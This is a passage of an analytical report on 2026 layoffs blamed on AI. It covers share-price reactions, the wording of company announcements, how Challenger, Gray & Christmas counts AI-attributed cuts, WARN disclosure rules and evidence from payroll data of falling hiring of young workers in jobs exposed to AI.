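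Refilled jobs and work sent abroad are the clearest signs that AI didn't do all of the work. In November 2026 the airline Qantas announced 850 job cuts. It is working with the consultancy Accenture on a reorganisation built around AI, and plans to send some of its office work abroad. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reports that the Australian Services Union accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". Telstra, an Australian telecoms company, also cut jobs in its AI joint venture with Accenture and moved some of the work to India.

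Offshoring doesn't rule out AI, however. A company might automate half of a team's work and send the rest abroad, in which case the union and the company would each be right about half of the jobs. The evidence can also take a year or more to appear. Even a company that neither rehires nor moves the work may have stopped doing it rather than automated it. Riemer and Peter suggest watching what kinds of people companies hire next. New staff with different skills would suggest that a company is reorganising around AI, whereas a company that only keeps the payroll savings strengthens the case that AI was an excuse.

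### Why over-hiring and AI can both be true

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees but only enough work for 900. AI tools then cut the hours this work takes by 15%, so the company needs 765 people and lays off 235. It could have laid off 100 of them without AI, and the tools account for the other 135. If the chief executive attributes all 235 layoffs to AI, the claim is true of 57% of them and an excuse for the other 43%. A critic who attributes them all to over-hiring makes a larger error, because over-hiring accounts for only 100.

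The calculation assumes that the company would have laid off the 100 surplus people anyway, which may not be true. Managers can put up with overstaffing for years, because layoffs hurt morale and draw attention to their own mistakes. AI tools may give managers a reason to look closely at who does what, making the surplus hard to ignore.

Andreessen's phrase "silver bullet excuse" raises the possibility that some managers had long wanted to cut jobs and acted only when AI gave them an explanation that others would accept. AI would then have caused the layoffs under the counterfactual test, since the managers would have kept those people without the excitement about AI. But no software would have taken over the work, and the stated reason would be false. Altman's definition of AI washing would exclude these layoffs because the companies would not otherwise have made them, but the people who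 lost their jobs would have good reason to call the AI explanation an excuse.

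## Share prices and the wording of layoff announcements

Shares in most companies that blamed AI for a layoff did not rise, although Block's rose by more than 20%. Sceptics of the AI explanation, such as Carl-Benedikt Frey of Oxford, often assume instead that investors reward it. In November 2026 Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, called AI "the kind of thing investors want to hear" in CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*.

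### How an event study works

Economists use an event study to estimate how a piece of news affected a share price. They first look at several months of earlier prices to see how the share normally moves with the market. They then subtract the return that this pattern predicts from the actual return around the announcement:

abnormal return = share's return − (α + β × market's return)

Here β measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is its average return when the market doesn't move. If α is zero and β is 1.5, a 1% rise in the market predicts a 1.5% rise in the share. If the share rises 5% instead, its abnormal return is 3.5%. A simpler version subtracts the return of a market index from the share's return.

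Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over a few days, called the event window. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), which applies this method to news about AI agents, uses a window from the day before each event to the day after, as well as other windows for the main event.

Choosing the window takes judgement, because a short one can miss a slow reaction and a long one picks up other news. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Investors can also react before an announcement if the plans leak. Reuters reported Meta's layoff plans almost six weeks before the company announced any layoffs, so a window around the announcement would miss investors' first reaction.

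If a company publishes its quarterly results on the day it announces a layoff, an event study measures the reaction to all of that day's news and can't isolate the effect of the layoff.

### Block's rise of more than 20%

Block's shares closed at $54.53 on 26 February and reached nearly $69 in after-hours trading, Kurtenbach reported. Block announced the 4,000 job cuts alongside its fourth-quarter results and new forecasts. The table compares some of these figures with analysts' expectations, drawing on SiliconANGLE's *Block rallies after Dorsey slashes 40% of workforce in AI-native reset* (2026) and Bitcoin Magazine.

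| | Block | Analysts' expectation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted earnings per share, fourth quarter | $0.65 | $0.64 | +1.6% |
| Revenue, fourth quarter | $6.25 billion | $6.29 billion | −0.6% |
| Gross profit, first-quarter forecast | $2.80 billion | $2.72 billion | +2.9% |
| Operating income, first-quarter forecast | $600 million | $574 million | +4.5% |

These surprises were modest, and the share price rose by about a quarter, so the layoff probably explains much of the rise. But Block also raised its full-year forecasts, to growth of 18% in gross profit and 54% in profit. The finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Fortune (2026) that this outlook reflected savings the company expected from AI. The profit forecast therefore already included some of the layoff's effect, so the two were not separate pieces of news.

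Investors may also have been responding to the savings rather than to the AI explanation. Block has roughly 600 million shares, so a rise of $14 a share added about $8.4 billion to its value, about ten times the $800 million to $900 million that it expects to save each year before tax. An investor who thought Block could cut 4,000 jobs without losing many customers could reasonably pay that much for a lasting increase in profit, whether or not AI was doing the work.

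The calculation would be the same if Jack Dorsey had blamed only over-hiring. The AI explanation could still have helped the share price by persuading investors that Block would keep growing with a much smaller staff. To isolate its effect, a researcher would need a similar company that made the same cut and published similar results, but gave a different reason.

### What happened after other announcements

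In an August 2026 article republished by The Irish Times, the Financial Times analysed a year of layoff announcements. The company's share price rose the next day in fewer than half of the cases. Over the next 30 trading days, or about six weeks, companies that cited AI as a factor in job cuts did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq, a US share index dominated by technology companies.

The article doesn't give the number of announcements, which is needed to judge whether chance could explain a gap of almost 10%. If a share's daily return typically differs from the index's by 3%, the gap over six weeks (30 trading days) will typically be about 16% (3% × √30). Averaging over 25 unrelated companies would reduce the typical gap to about 3 percentage points, so a gap of almost 10% would be hard to attribute to chance. But software companies' shares tend to fall together, so 25 of them provide less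 evidence than 25 unrelated companies would.

Ma and his colleagues studied announcements by US public companies over five years. The average return around AI-related layoff announcements was close to zero, and more than half of the announcements had a reaction that was negative or close to zero. An average near zero can include large differences between companies. If one company's shares rise 25% and twelve others fall 2% each, the average is almost zero, although nearly all the companies lost value.

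Two other analyses come from Goldman Sachs and the broadcaster CNBC. Particle News summarises the Goldman Sachs analysis, and Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026) reports CNBC's figures.

| Analysis | Announcements studied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, in The Irish Times | AI-related cuts in the year to August 2026 | Fewer than half rose the next day; almost 10% behind the Nasdaq after 30 trading days |
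| Ma | AI-related cuts by US public companies over five years | Average return close to zero |
| Goldman Sachs, in Particle News | Cuts presented as automation or restructuring | Average fall of about 2% |
| CNBC, in Briefs | AI-linked cuts at 23 companies in the S&P 500 index | 13 companies' shares were lower on 15 May 2026 than on the day of the announcement |

CNBC's result is the weakest of the four. If each share were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 13 of 23 would fall about a third of the time. The comparison also doesn't adjust for movements in the wider market, and it covers a different length of time for each company. TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥* (2026) presents the average fall of 25% as showing how investors judged AI-related layoffs, but that figure covers only the companies whose shares fell.

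These results don't suggest that investors dependably reward companies for blaming AI, but they don't show that the AI explanation made shares fall, either. Many of the companies in the Financial Times analysis sold software, and investors had been selling software shares for months because of AI. If software shares as a group trailed the Nasdaq by 8% over the same six weeks, a company that trailed it by 10% would be only 2% behind similar companies.

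Goldman found that companies that cut jobs had faster-growing debt and interest costs, and slower-growing profits, than others in the same industry. Their shares might have done badly whatever reason they gave for the layoffs.

The Financial Times' two results also suggest that investors were not simply reacting to the word "AI". Roughly half of shares rise on an ordinary day, so a figure of slightly under half would suggest almost no immediate effect. Investors can take a few days to digest news, as they did with DeepSeek, but an explanation in a press release is much easier to understand than a new AI model. If the shares lost most of the 10% over the following weeks, later news is a more likely cause than the wording.

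Goldman's analysis, which comes closest to comparing explanations, found that shares fell further when companies spoke of "restructuring" than when they spoke of automation. Naming AI may therefore hurt the share price less than citing restructuring does, even if it doesn't raise it. But companies that say they are restructuring may have worse problems, which could also explain the larger falls.

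Chris Armstrong, a strategist at Berenberg bank, argued in 金融界's *AI浪潮推动企业裁员 美股财报季重组公告料同比增20%* (2026) that investors care most about whether a company is adapting while its business is healthy or cutting because it has to. Microsoft and PayPal shares rose slightly after the companies disclosed job cuts during the autumn results season, while Volvo Cars' shares fell sharply when it expanded its layoffs because of collapsing demand in Asia.

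PayPal's announcement in May fits his view. The company announced a 20% cut to its workforce along with a second-quarter profit forecast below expectations, according to MT Newswires (2026). It planned to use AI to reduce duplicated work and to save about $1.5 billion over two to three years. But Interactive Brokers reported that investors wanted a clearer plan and PayPal's most profitable business was still growing slowly. Block had also promised savings from AI, but alongside strong growth.

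### How the wording changed

By the summer, some executives were careful to separate their layoffs from AI. Axios described a shift from boasting about how much labour AI could replace to more cautious statements about how it was changing work. The table compares some of the summer's announcements with two earlier ones.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Jobs cut | AI's role, according to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
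| 26 February | Block | over 4,000 | AI tools let a much smaller team do more |
| May | Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange | about 700 | The company will rebuild around "AI-native" teams |
| 6 July | Microsoft | about 4,800 | AI is not replacing these roles, but it is changing how work gets done |
| 23 July | Patreon, where fans pay creators | 93 | AI does not replace people, but it affects how Patreon operates |
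| 5 August | Etsy, an online craft marketplace | about 220 | AI did not drive the cuts, but it is changing the skills Etsy needs |

In *The latest in our company transformation*, Microsoft's Coleman told staff that the roles being cut were "not being replaced by AI", but also that software could now automate some daily tasks. She wrote that Microsoft was moving people and investment to its priorities, including placing engineers with customers to help them adopt new technology. Her denial does not rule out cuts made to free money for AI or to respond to the way AI is changing the software market.

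About a third of Microsoft's cuts, 1,600 of 4,800 jobs, were in its Xbox video-game business and have a more ordinary explanation. Fortune's *‘Our business today is not healthy’* (2026) described them as part of an attempt to "reset" the division. Microsoft had also moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles over the previous year, so a count of layoffs does not capture all the changes in its need for staff.

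Patreon's chief executive, Jack Conte, likewise denied that AI could replace people, but not that it had contributed to the layoffs. 404 Media's *Patreon Lays Off 20 Percent of Its Workforce* quotes his email to staff, which said that AI tools were no substitute for his colleagues' creativity and judgement but that AI had "fundamentally transformed" the technology industry. Net Influencer reports that he attributed the cuts to a need to lower costs after profound change in Patreon's market over the previous six months.

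He did not say how much of that change was due to AI. The Next Web's *Patreon cut 20% of its staff* called his explanation a "careful non-answer". That is a little harsh, since he did say whether AI was replacing people. But he left open the possibility that Patreon would have kept some of the 93 jobs if AI had not improved.

Etsy went furthest in denying AI's role. Its chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, said the cuts "weren't driven by AI", a broader claim than saying that AI wasn't replacing workers. She also told shareholders that the cuts were "not a cost cutting move", according to The Next Web's *Etsy is cutting 12% of its staff*, and presented them as a way to move faster. Most of the jobs were in product development and engineering, where AI tools are strong, so outsiders can't rule out that the tools influenced which jobs Etsy cut.

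Etsy would also be a poor test of whether investors reward companies for denying AI's role. It reported its results on the day of the layoffs, according to a correction to McLymore's *Etsy lays off 12% of workforce as part of restructuring plan*. Revenue beat forecasts, and Etsy raised its outlook and announced a $2 billion share buyback. Any rise in the share price could have come from that news.

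Before the summer, the chief executives of Amazon and Atlassian had already played down the idea that AI was replacing their staff. Other companies still linked layoffs to AI, including the Israeli software company monday.com, which laid off more than 600 people in July. Shahaf (2026), in ynet's *המשקיעים דורשים את ליטרת הבשר שלהם*, asked whether the explanation from monday.com's two chief executives was believable and whether the layoffs would give them more time with investors.

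### Public opinion and staff morale

The public was worried about AI, so executives had good reason to be careful. In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,287 US adults in mid-August, 61% said AI would ultimately mean fewer economic opportunities for most people, and 21% said it would mean more. In a late-June Pew survey, 73% of Americans under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades. Ma cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which half of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work.

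Employees had also become more critical of AI. In 2019, 81% of Glassdoor employer reviews that mentioned AI were positive about it, compared with 43% in 2026, according to HCAMag's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*. Mentions of AI more than tripled between May 2025 and May 2026. The people writing about AI in 2019 were probably a small group with a special interest in it, so the fall may partly reflect a change in who was writing. But Ma and his colleagues found that employees' comments about AI were most critical when they were about job security.

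Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas told Axios that a company can damage its reputation if people think it is working hard to replace employees with software. An Etsy spokesperson said the company had chosen its wording deliberately to say that it was not replacing people and that employees needed new skills as AI became part of their work. The spokesperson added that leaders had to be specific to avoid being seen as "just one of the many".

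That is direct evidence that concern about Etsy's reputation shaped its statement, though the statement may still be true. The polls can't show that public opinion changed the other companies' wording, and the CBS poll came after all three summer announcements. Microsoft, Patreon and Etsy may also have laid people off for different reasons than Block did.

Executives who deny AI's role in layoffs can have as much to gain as those who emphasise it. Before a layoff, investors want proof that AI spending is paying off, but afterwards managers need the remaining staff to keep using AI tools. If citing AI does not reliably raise the share price but makes employees fear for their jobs, a company has little reason to cite it, even when AI contributed to the cuts. The number of job cuts that US employers attributed to AI fell from August to October. More careful wording could explain part of that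 fall, even if AI's effect on jobs had not changed.

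## How job cuts blamed on AI are counted and disclosed

Most national figures for AI-attributed layoffs in the United States, including the drop from August to October, come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The firm's totals of announced job cuts go back to 1989, but it first listed AI as a reason in May 2023.

By the end of November 2026, the firm had attributed 142,393 of the year's job cuts to AI, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026). The total is based on employers' statements about their own plans, so what it measures depends on which plans the firm counts and how it classifies the reasons employers give.

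### What counts as a job cut

The firm counts job cuts that US-based employers announce. CME Group (2026), an exchange operator that summarises the monthly report for traders, says the data come from state labour departments. The firm evidently uses other sources too, because its reports also discuss company announcements and a trade union's press release.

Announced job cuts can include vacancies that an employer closes and hiring plans that it withdraws, according to an earlier summary by CME Group (2025), so they may not involve any layoffs. When an employer gives a range or a plan that runs for several years, Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the announced figure, according to its *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026). A plan to cut 12,000 jobs evenly over four years would therefore add all 12,000 to one month's total, although it amounts to 250 jobs a month.

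The count also misses jobs that disappear when a company stops replacing people who resign, if there is no announcement to record. Executives expected much of the reduction from AI to happen this way.

### One reason for each job

The firm then files each cut under the reason the employer gives. Human Resources Director pointed out that this is not an independent measure of what caused the cut.

The August report has 26 categories, including AI, bankruptcy, a cattle shortage and "no reason provided". Their totals add up to exactly the 529,914 cuts announced by then, so no job is counted under two reasons. But employers often give several. If a company blames AI, slow sales and surplus managers for the same 1,000 cuts, the firm compiling the report has to choose one category or divide the cuts among them. Atlassian, for example, linked its 1,600 cuts to AI, enterprise sales and profitability.

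Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) counted job cuts at Visa, the payments company, as AI cuts. Visa had announced a 7% reduction and attributed it to an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work. Challenger's AI category can therefore include cuts by an employer that doesn't claim AI already does the work of the people leaving.

The other case was much smaller and harder to classify. Montefiore, a Bronx hospital system, adopted software from a company called Datavant and then eliminated the jobs of 12 utilization review nurses, who check whether patients' treatment is necessary. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, and hospital leaders called that description misleading. Datavant advertises its AI tools, but the hospital had not made clear which Datavant product it was using. The firm counting the cuts filed these 12 under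 "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a category for employers that give new technology as the main reason and allude to AI without directly tying it to the cuts.

This in-between category was once larger than the AI category. By the end of September 2025, the firm had recorded 20,219 cuts as possibly AI and 17,375 as AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* (2025). Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) shows no further cuts recorded as possibly AI that year. In 2026, the 12 nurses were still the category's only entry by the end of August.

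The change affects the growth rate. AI-attributed cuts in the first 11 months of the year rose from 54,694 in 2025 to 142,393 in 2026, an increase of 160%. If the "possibly AI" cuts are included in both years, the increase is about 90%, assuming few more came in the autumn. That is still a large rise, but some of the 160% may come from employers naming AI where they would previously have cited new technology. The firm may also have become more willing to interpret employers' statements as referring to AI.

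### What the AI category mixes together

The first job cuts attributed to AI came in May 2023 and totaled 3,900, all in the technology industry, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2023 Layoffs Jump on Tech, Retail, Auto* (2023). They made up more than nine-tenths of the 4,247 AI-attributed cuts the firm recorded that year.

The category has always included more than jobs replaced by AI. Fortune (2024) reported that by February 2024 it covered cuts made to free money for hiring people with AI experience, as well as cuts made because the technology had replaced tasks. CME Group (2026) quoted Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, as saying in April 2026 that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". The same total can therefore include cuts at Block, which said AI tools let a smaller team do more, and at Pinterest,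 which planned to spend more on AI. The figure of 142,393 is not a count of people whose work was taken over by AI.

It is also unclear whether the number overstates or understates the cuts that AI caused. In 2024 Challenger told Fortune that the firm was "certainly undercounting", because AI was eliminating more jobs than employers attributed to it. Critics who suspect AI washing think the number is too high.

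In the August figures, employers had attributed 116,175 cuts to AI and 214,857 to economic conditions, restructuring or cost-cutting. If AI caused one in ten of the second group, the AI total was about 21,500 too low. If employers would have made half of the AI-attributed cuts anyway, it was about 58,000 too high. Both fractions are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the true ones.

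### The figures month by month

AI-attributed cuts rose from 12,742 in 2024, according to Eastern Mirror (2026), to 54,836 in 2025. October accounted for more than half of the 2025 total, with 31,039 cuts, a figure derived from the September total and Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) for November. Even in October, employers attributed more cuts to cost-cutting (50,437) than to AI, according to the firm's *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025).

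The table for 2026 uses Challenger, Gray & Christmas' summer reports, including the *Challenger Report* (2026) for June. It takes the firm's figures for March from Trading Economics' *US Job Cuts at 3-Month High*, for April from CME Group, for May from Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (2026), and for October and November from International Business Times. The AI figures for January and February combined and for September come from subtracting the other months from the running totals.

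| Month in 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 156,742 | 12,304 | 8% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
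| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| **Total** | **692,510** | **142,393** | **21%** |

AI was the most cited reason for job cuts in each month from March to July, and the number of cuts attributed to it in May was the highest since the firm began tracking the category. By the end of July, employers had attributed 112,713 cuts to AI, or 24% of the total. The share fell to 21% by November because employers attributed fewer cuts to AI from August to October.

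Overall, announced job cuts through November 2026 were 41% lower than in the same period of 2025, when they totalled 1,170,821. Much of the difference comes from the federal government. In 2025 the firm attributed 293,753 cuts to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, and nothing comparable happened in 2026. Excluding government jobs, the decline is about 22%.

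AI's share of announced job cuts rose from about 5% in the first 11 months of 2025 to 21% a year later, partly because the total fell. Had employers announced as many cuts in 2026 as in 2025, the 142,393 cuts attributed to AI would have been 12% of the total. The number of cuts is a better guide than the share to how often employers blame AI, because the share also depends on how many jobs are cut in the federal government, shops and warehouses.

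### Why the number fell from August to October

Employers attributed an average of about 20,100 job cuts a month to AI from March to July, and 2,900 a month from August to October. The August-to-October total was 8,688, or 6% of all job cuts announced in those three months.

Coding agents improved over the same months, so worse AI tools can't explain the drop in announced AI-related cuts. Managers may still have come to expect less of the tools, as Mark Zuckerberg did at Meta. If other executives did too, they would have had fewer such cuts to announce.

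Employers announced fewer job cuts in July than in any of the next three months, yet July had more cuts attributed to AI than those three months combined. A general lull in layoffs therefore doesn't explain the later drop in cuts attributed to AI either.

Layoffs in the technology industry fell from an average of about 23,100 a month between March and July to 7,500 between August and October. In the earlier period, job cuts attributed to AI equaled 87% of the technology total. If that ratio had held, AI-attributed cuts would have fallen to about 6,500 a month, but they fell to 2,900. The ratio is rough, because employers outside technology also cite AI and technology companies also give other reasons. Still, it suggests that the decline in technology layoffs explains much of the drop in AI-attributed cuts, but not all of it.

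This may be partly because executives are choosing their words more carefully. But Andy Challenger described the opposite trend in the firm's July report, saying that messaging had swung "from hedging to aggressively citing" AI because naming it could attract investors, even as it put off employees. His description fits the spring better than the months that followed.

Chance could also account for much of the gap, because a few large employers dominate the monthly totals. One more announcement the size of Meta's in April, about 8,000 jobs, would have nearly doubled the AI figure for the three months. Three months of data is therefore too little to tell whether companies changed their wording or no large company happened to cite AI.

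### November and the companies outside technology

Job cuts attributed to AI rose in November to more than 16 times their October level. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), the firm's own account of the month, puts all announced cuts at 75,321, the most for any November since 2022. Employers blamed economic conditions for a third of them and AI for 28%, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026).

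The mix of employers citing AI had also changed. Andy Challenger said it included consumer products makers and insurers as well as technology companies. As late as July, he had described AI-related cuts outside technology as limited, and the firm had attributed only one health care layoff to AI, which affected 39 people at a telehealth provider.

The industry totals support him. Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts for all reasons in November. Even if all of those were attributed to AI, at least 14,043 of the AI-attributed cuts, or two-thirds, came from other industries. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record. Even if all of those were also attributed to AI, at least 8,332 AI-attributed cuts came from outside both industries.

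Consumer products is the most likely source of those, because the industry announced 16,807 cuts, its highest monthly total since at least 2012. Procter & Gamble, the household goods maker, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) reports that Andy Challenger gave Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate as examples. Procter & Gamble is based in Ohio, where announced cuts rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790. Challenger's firm lists a cut under either the place where it happens or the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement, so this one plan may account for much of Ohio's increase.

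If so, a large part of November's AI total is jobs that Procter & Gamble expects to eliminate over about four years, and the jump from October reflects when the company published its plan more than how many people lost their jobs that month.

The plan may also involve a different technology. Product supply means making and shipping goods, and CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) describes the plan as cutting staff through automation. Factories and warehouses can automate with robots and conveyor systems that have little in common with the coding agents behind Block's claims. The firm has a separate category for automation and had attributed 1,353 cuts to it by August, but cuts are hard to classify when an employer mentions both AI and automation. Allstate is closer to the technology companies, since much of an insurer's work is handling documents and answering customers.

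In the August report, consumer products cuts reached 10,057 for the month, partly because of announcements by Procter & Gamble and the cosmetics company Estée Lauder. AI-attributed cuts across all industries totaled 3,462, so at least 6,595 of the consumer products cuts were for other stated reasons. The industry was already cutting heavily before it became an example of AI's spread beyond technology.

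### Why other trackers have different totals

Other trackers use different rules. Duarte (2025) keeps a running *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* for Programs.com, a guide to degree courses. By the start of October, it covered 172,871 affected employees at 37 companies in 2026. The table compares its totals with the Challenger firm's totals for the first nine months of 2026.

| Year of announcement | Challenger, Gray & Christmas | Duarte | Duarte's total as a multiple |
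|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12,742 | 42,698 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 150,606 | 2.7 |
| 2026, to the start of October | 120,136 | 172,871 | 1.4 |

The two counts differ in trend as well as level. AI-attributed cuts in nine months of 2026 were more than double those in all of 2025 by the Challenger firm's count, but only 15% higher by Duarte's.

Part of the gap exists because Duarte includes companies based outside the United States, such as the British bank HSBC, the Indian technology services company TCS and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. His list is also short, so a single large employer can change a year's total substantially. Citigroup's target of 20,000 job cuts makes up almost half of his figure for 2024. Like the Challenger firm, he counts a multi-year target in the year the company announces it.

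Duarte also seems to apply his own rule loosely. He says he includes layoffs where a company directly named AI or automation as a driver. But his list includes all 30,000 of Amazon's corporate job cuts, although the company's January memo about the last 16,000 did not mention AI. For ASML, he notes that the company cut 1,700 jobs while announcing record orders driven by the AI boom, and quotes its finance chief on acting from "a moment of strength". Neither detail indicates that AI led ASML to cut jobs. These two entries account for about a tenth of his 2026 total.

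The website Layoffs.fyi has tracked layoffs at technology companies around the world since 2020, whatever reason the companies give. Its total can be larger than a count of AI-attributed cuts because it includes layoffs not attributed to AI, but it would leave out cuts at a consumer goods company such as Procter & Gamble.

Other trackers use the WARN notices that employers file before a mass layoff. One of them, layofftracker.us, scans machine-readable state databases, and its staff collect the other notices by hand. Some states publish only the company, the date and the number of workers. The notices are more precise than a press release because they usually concern particular workplaces, but they still describe only plans. An employer may later change the number or withdraw the notice, according to *What we do*, the methods page of another WARN database.

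Accurate counts of the same layoff can differ widely depending on the region they cover. For Atlassian's March layoff, a worldwide tracker would record about 1,600 jobs, and one limited to North America about 640. The company's WARN notice in Washington state covered 63. Anyone adding up notices from several states also has to avoid counting a layoff twice, once when the company announces the total and again when it files the notices.

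### What employers have to disclose

All of these counts rely on the employer's own explanation, which they cannot verify and US law does little to test. Federal law generally requires employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. The notice is meant to give workers time to look for other jobs and local agencies time to help them, so it has to say which jobs will go, where and when, but not whether technology is the cause.

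In March 2025, New York began asking employers on its WARN form whether technological innovation or automation was a reason for the layoff and, if so, which technology was involved. No employer answered yes in the first months after the change.

In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. As introduced, it would require large companies and federal agencies to report job losses, hiring and unfilled jobs due to AI to the Department of Labor every quarter. The reports would cover changes that a count of layoffs misses, such as Meta's unfilled roles and any AI specialists Pinterest hires. But employers would still have to judge for themselves which changes were due to AI.

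The blank boxes in New York can be consistent with what executives tell investors, although the two seem to conflict. An employer that cuts staff to pay for data centres can call the layoff AI-related in an earnings call and truthfully tell the state that automation did not cause it. So can a software company that cuts costs because investors fear AI will destroy its market. The right answer is less clear when a manager cuts staff because they expect AI to do the work next year, since no machine has replaced anyone yet. The answer is clearly yes only when AI has already replaced the workers.

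Statements to investors and answers on WARN forms also carry different risks. Executives talking to investors mostly describe the future, and US securities law gives companies some protection when a forecast turns out to be wrong, provided that they identify it as a forecast and warn of the risks. On a WARN form, an employer answers questions about a specific, current layoff. If it answers yes, a union, a journalist or a laid-off worker's lawyer has a definite statement to quote, and the company gains nothing by volunteering it. An employer who is unsure how much AI contributed therefore has a strong incentive to answer no.

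In the Montefiore dispute, the hospital's obligations depended on whether the software counted as AI. The nurses' new contract would require the hospital to meet union leaders if it was replacing workers with AI, and the union filed a class-action grievance over the 12 jobs. Hospital leaders therefore had a reason to resist the label and the union had a reason to insist on it, so neither side's account settles what the software did.

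Oracle's different explanations to staff and investors reflect similar incentives, although no such form was involved. Crediting AI was useful because Oracle wanted to show investors a return on its AI spending. Leaving AI out of the email to staff avoided telling thousands of people that software had made them unnecessary.

Andy Challenger expects companies to word their announcements more carefully as regulations take shape, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track. This is a drawback of disclosure rules, because his firm's figures depend on employers talking freely. A rule could still produce better information if it required employers to answer narrower questions. Employers can more easily say, and inspectors can more easily check, whether software now performs a particular task than whether AI was "a reason" for a layoff. Employers could also be asked separately about jobs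 cut to fund AI and jobs cut in anticipation of it. Otherwise, they could truthfully answer no and leave out most of the ways AI can lead to job losses.

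## Fewer jobs for beginners

Companies can use AI to shrink without dismissing anyone, by giving it work that beginners used to do and not replacing everyone who leaves. Jobs cut this way don't appear in layoff announcements or WARN notices. Studies of payrolls, online CVs and employment contracts suggest that something like this has been happening since late 2022, but economists disagree about how much of it is due to AI.

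### How a firm shrinks without a layoff

Suppose 10% of a firm's employees quit or retire each year, and the firm normally replaces them all. If AI tools let it replace only half, a staff of 10,000 would shrink by 5% a year, to 9,025 after two years. The firm would have lost nearly the same share of its staff as Atlassian or Meta cut with one announcement, but layoff trackers would not count those lost jobs.

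Beginners can bear almost all of the reduction. If half of the 1,000 usual recruits are new graduates, and the firm halves its hiring but takes on as many experienced people as before, it will hire no graduates at all. The firm shrinks by only 5% a year, and most of its employees may hardly notice.

Managers also have a reason to cut junior posts first. Beginners tend to get tasks that are easy to describe and check, such as fixing small bugs or reviewing routine contracts, and AI is good at many of them.

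### What payroll records show about young workers

The best-known evidence comes from three Stanford economists who use records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million US workers. In August 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. That November, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) put the relative decline at 16%. A new version in August 2026, with data to June, put it at 19% (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026).

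The gap grew slightly more slowly than it appears from those numbers. The 13% and 16% come from a statistical model that adjusts for whatever else was happening at each firm, but the 19% is a simple comparison. On the simple comparison, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in 11 months.

To make the comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The gap is:

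1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

The number of young people in exposed jobs therefore fell by 11%. The 19% figure is how far that number is below what it would have been if it had grown as fast as in other jobs.

Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. If customers had wanted less accounting or software, experienced accountants and programmers should have lost jobs too.

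The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. After 2022, young workers in jobs exposed to AI became less likely to leave or lose them, and the drop was at least as large as in the least exposed jobs. Mass dismissals of young staff would have made them more likely to lose their jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at whether people who use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for the tasks in each occupation hand them over completely or work on them with the model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tended to hand tasks over. In occupations that scored one standard deviation higher for this kind of automation, a fairly typical difference, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. For workers over 40, the difference was less than one point. This is the study's best evidence that AI itself had something to do with the change,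 since a general slump in office work would not obviously depend on how people use a chatbot.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the researchers ask whether AI is behind these changes and reply, "We cannot yet answer that question definitively."

### Junior staff at firms that adopt AI

The ADP records are anonymous, so the Stanford team can't tell which employers were using AI. Two Harvard economists, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), compared firms instead of occupations in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. They used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements collected by Revelio Labs, covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025,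 10,433 firms had done so. They made up less than 4% of the firms but employed about 16% of the workers.

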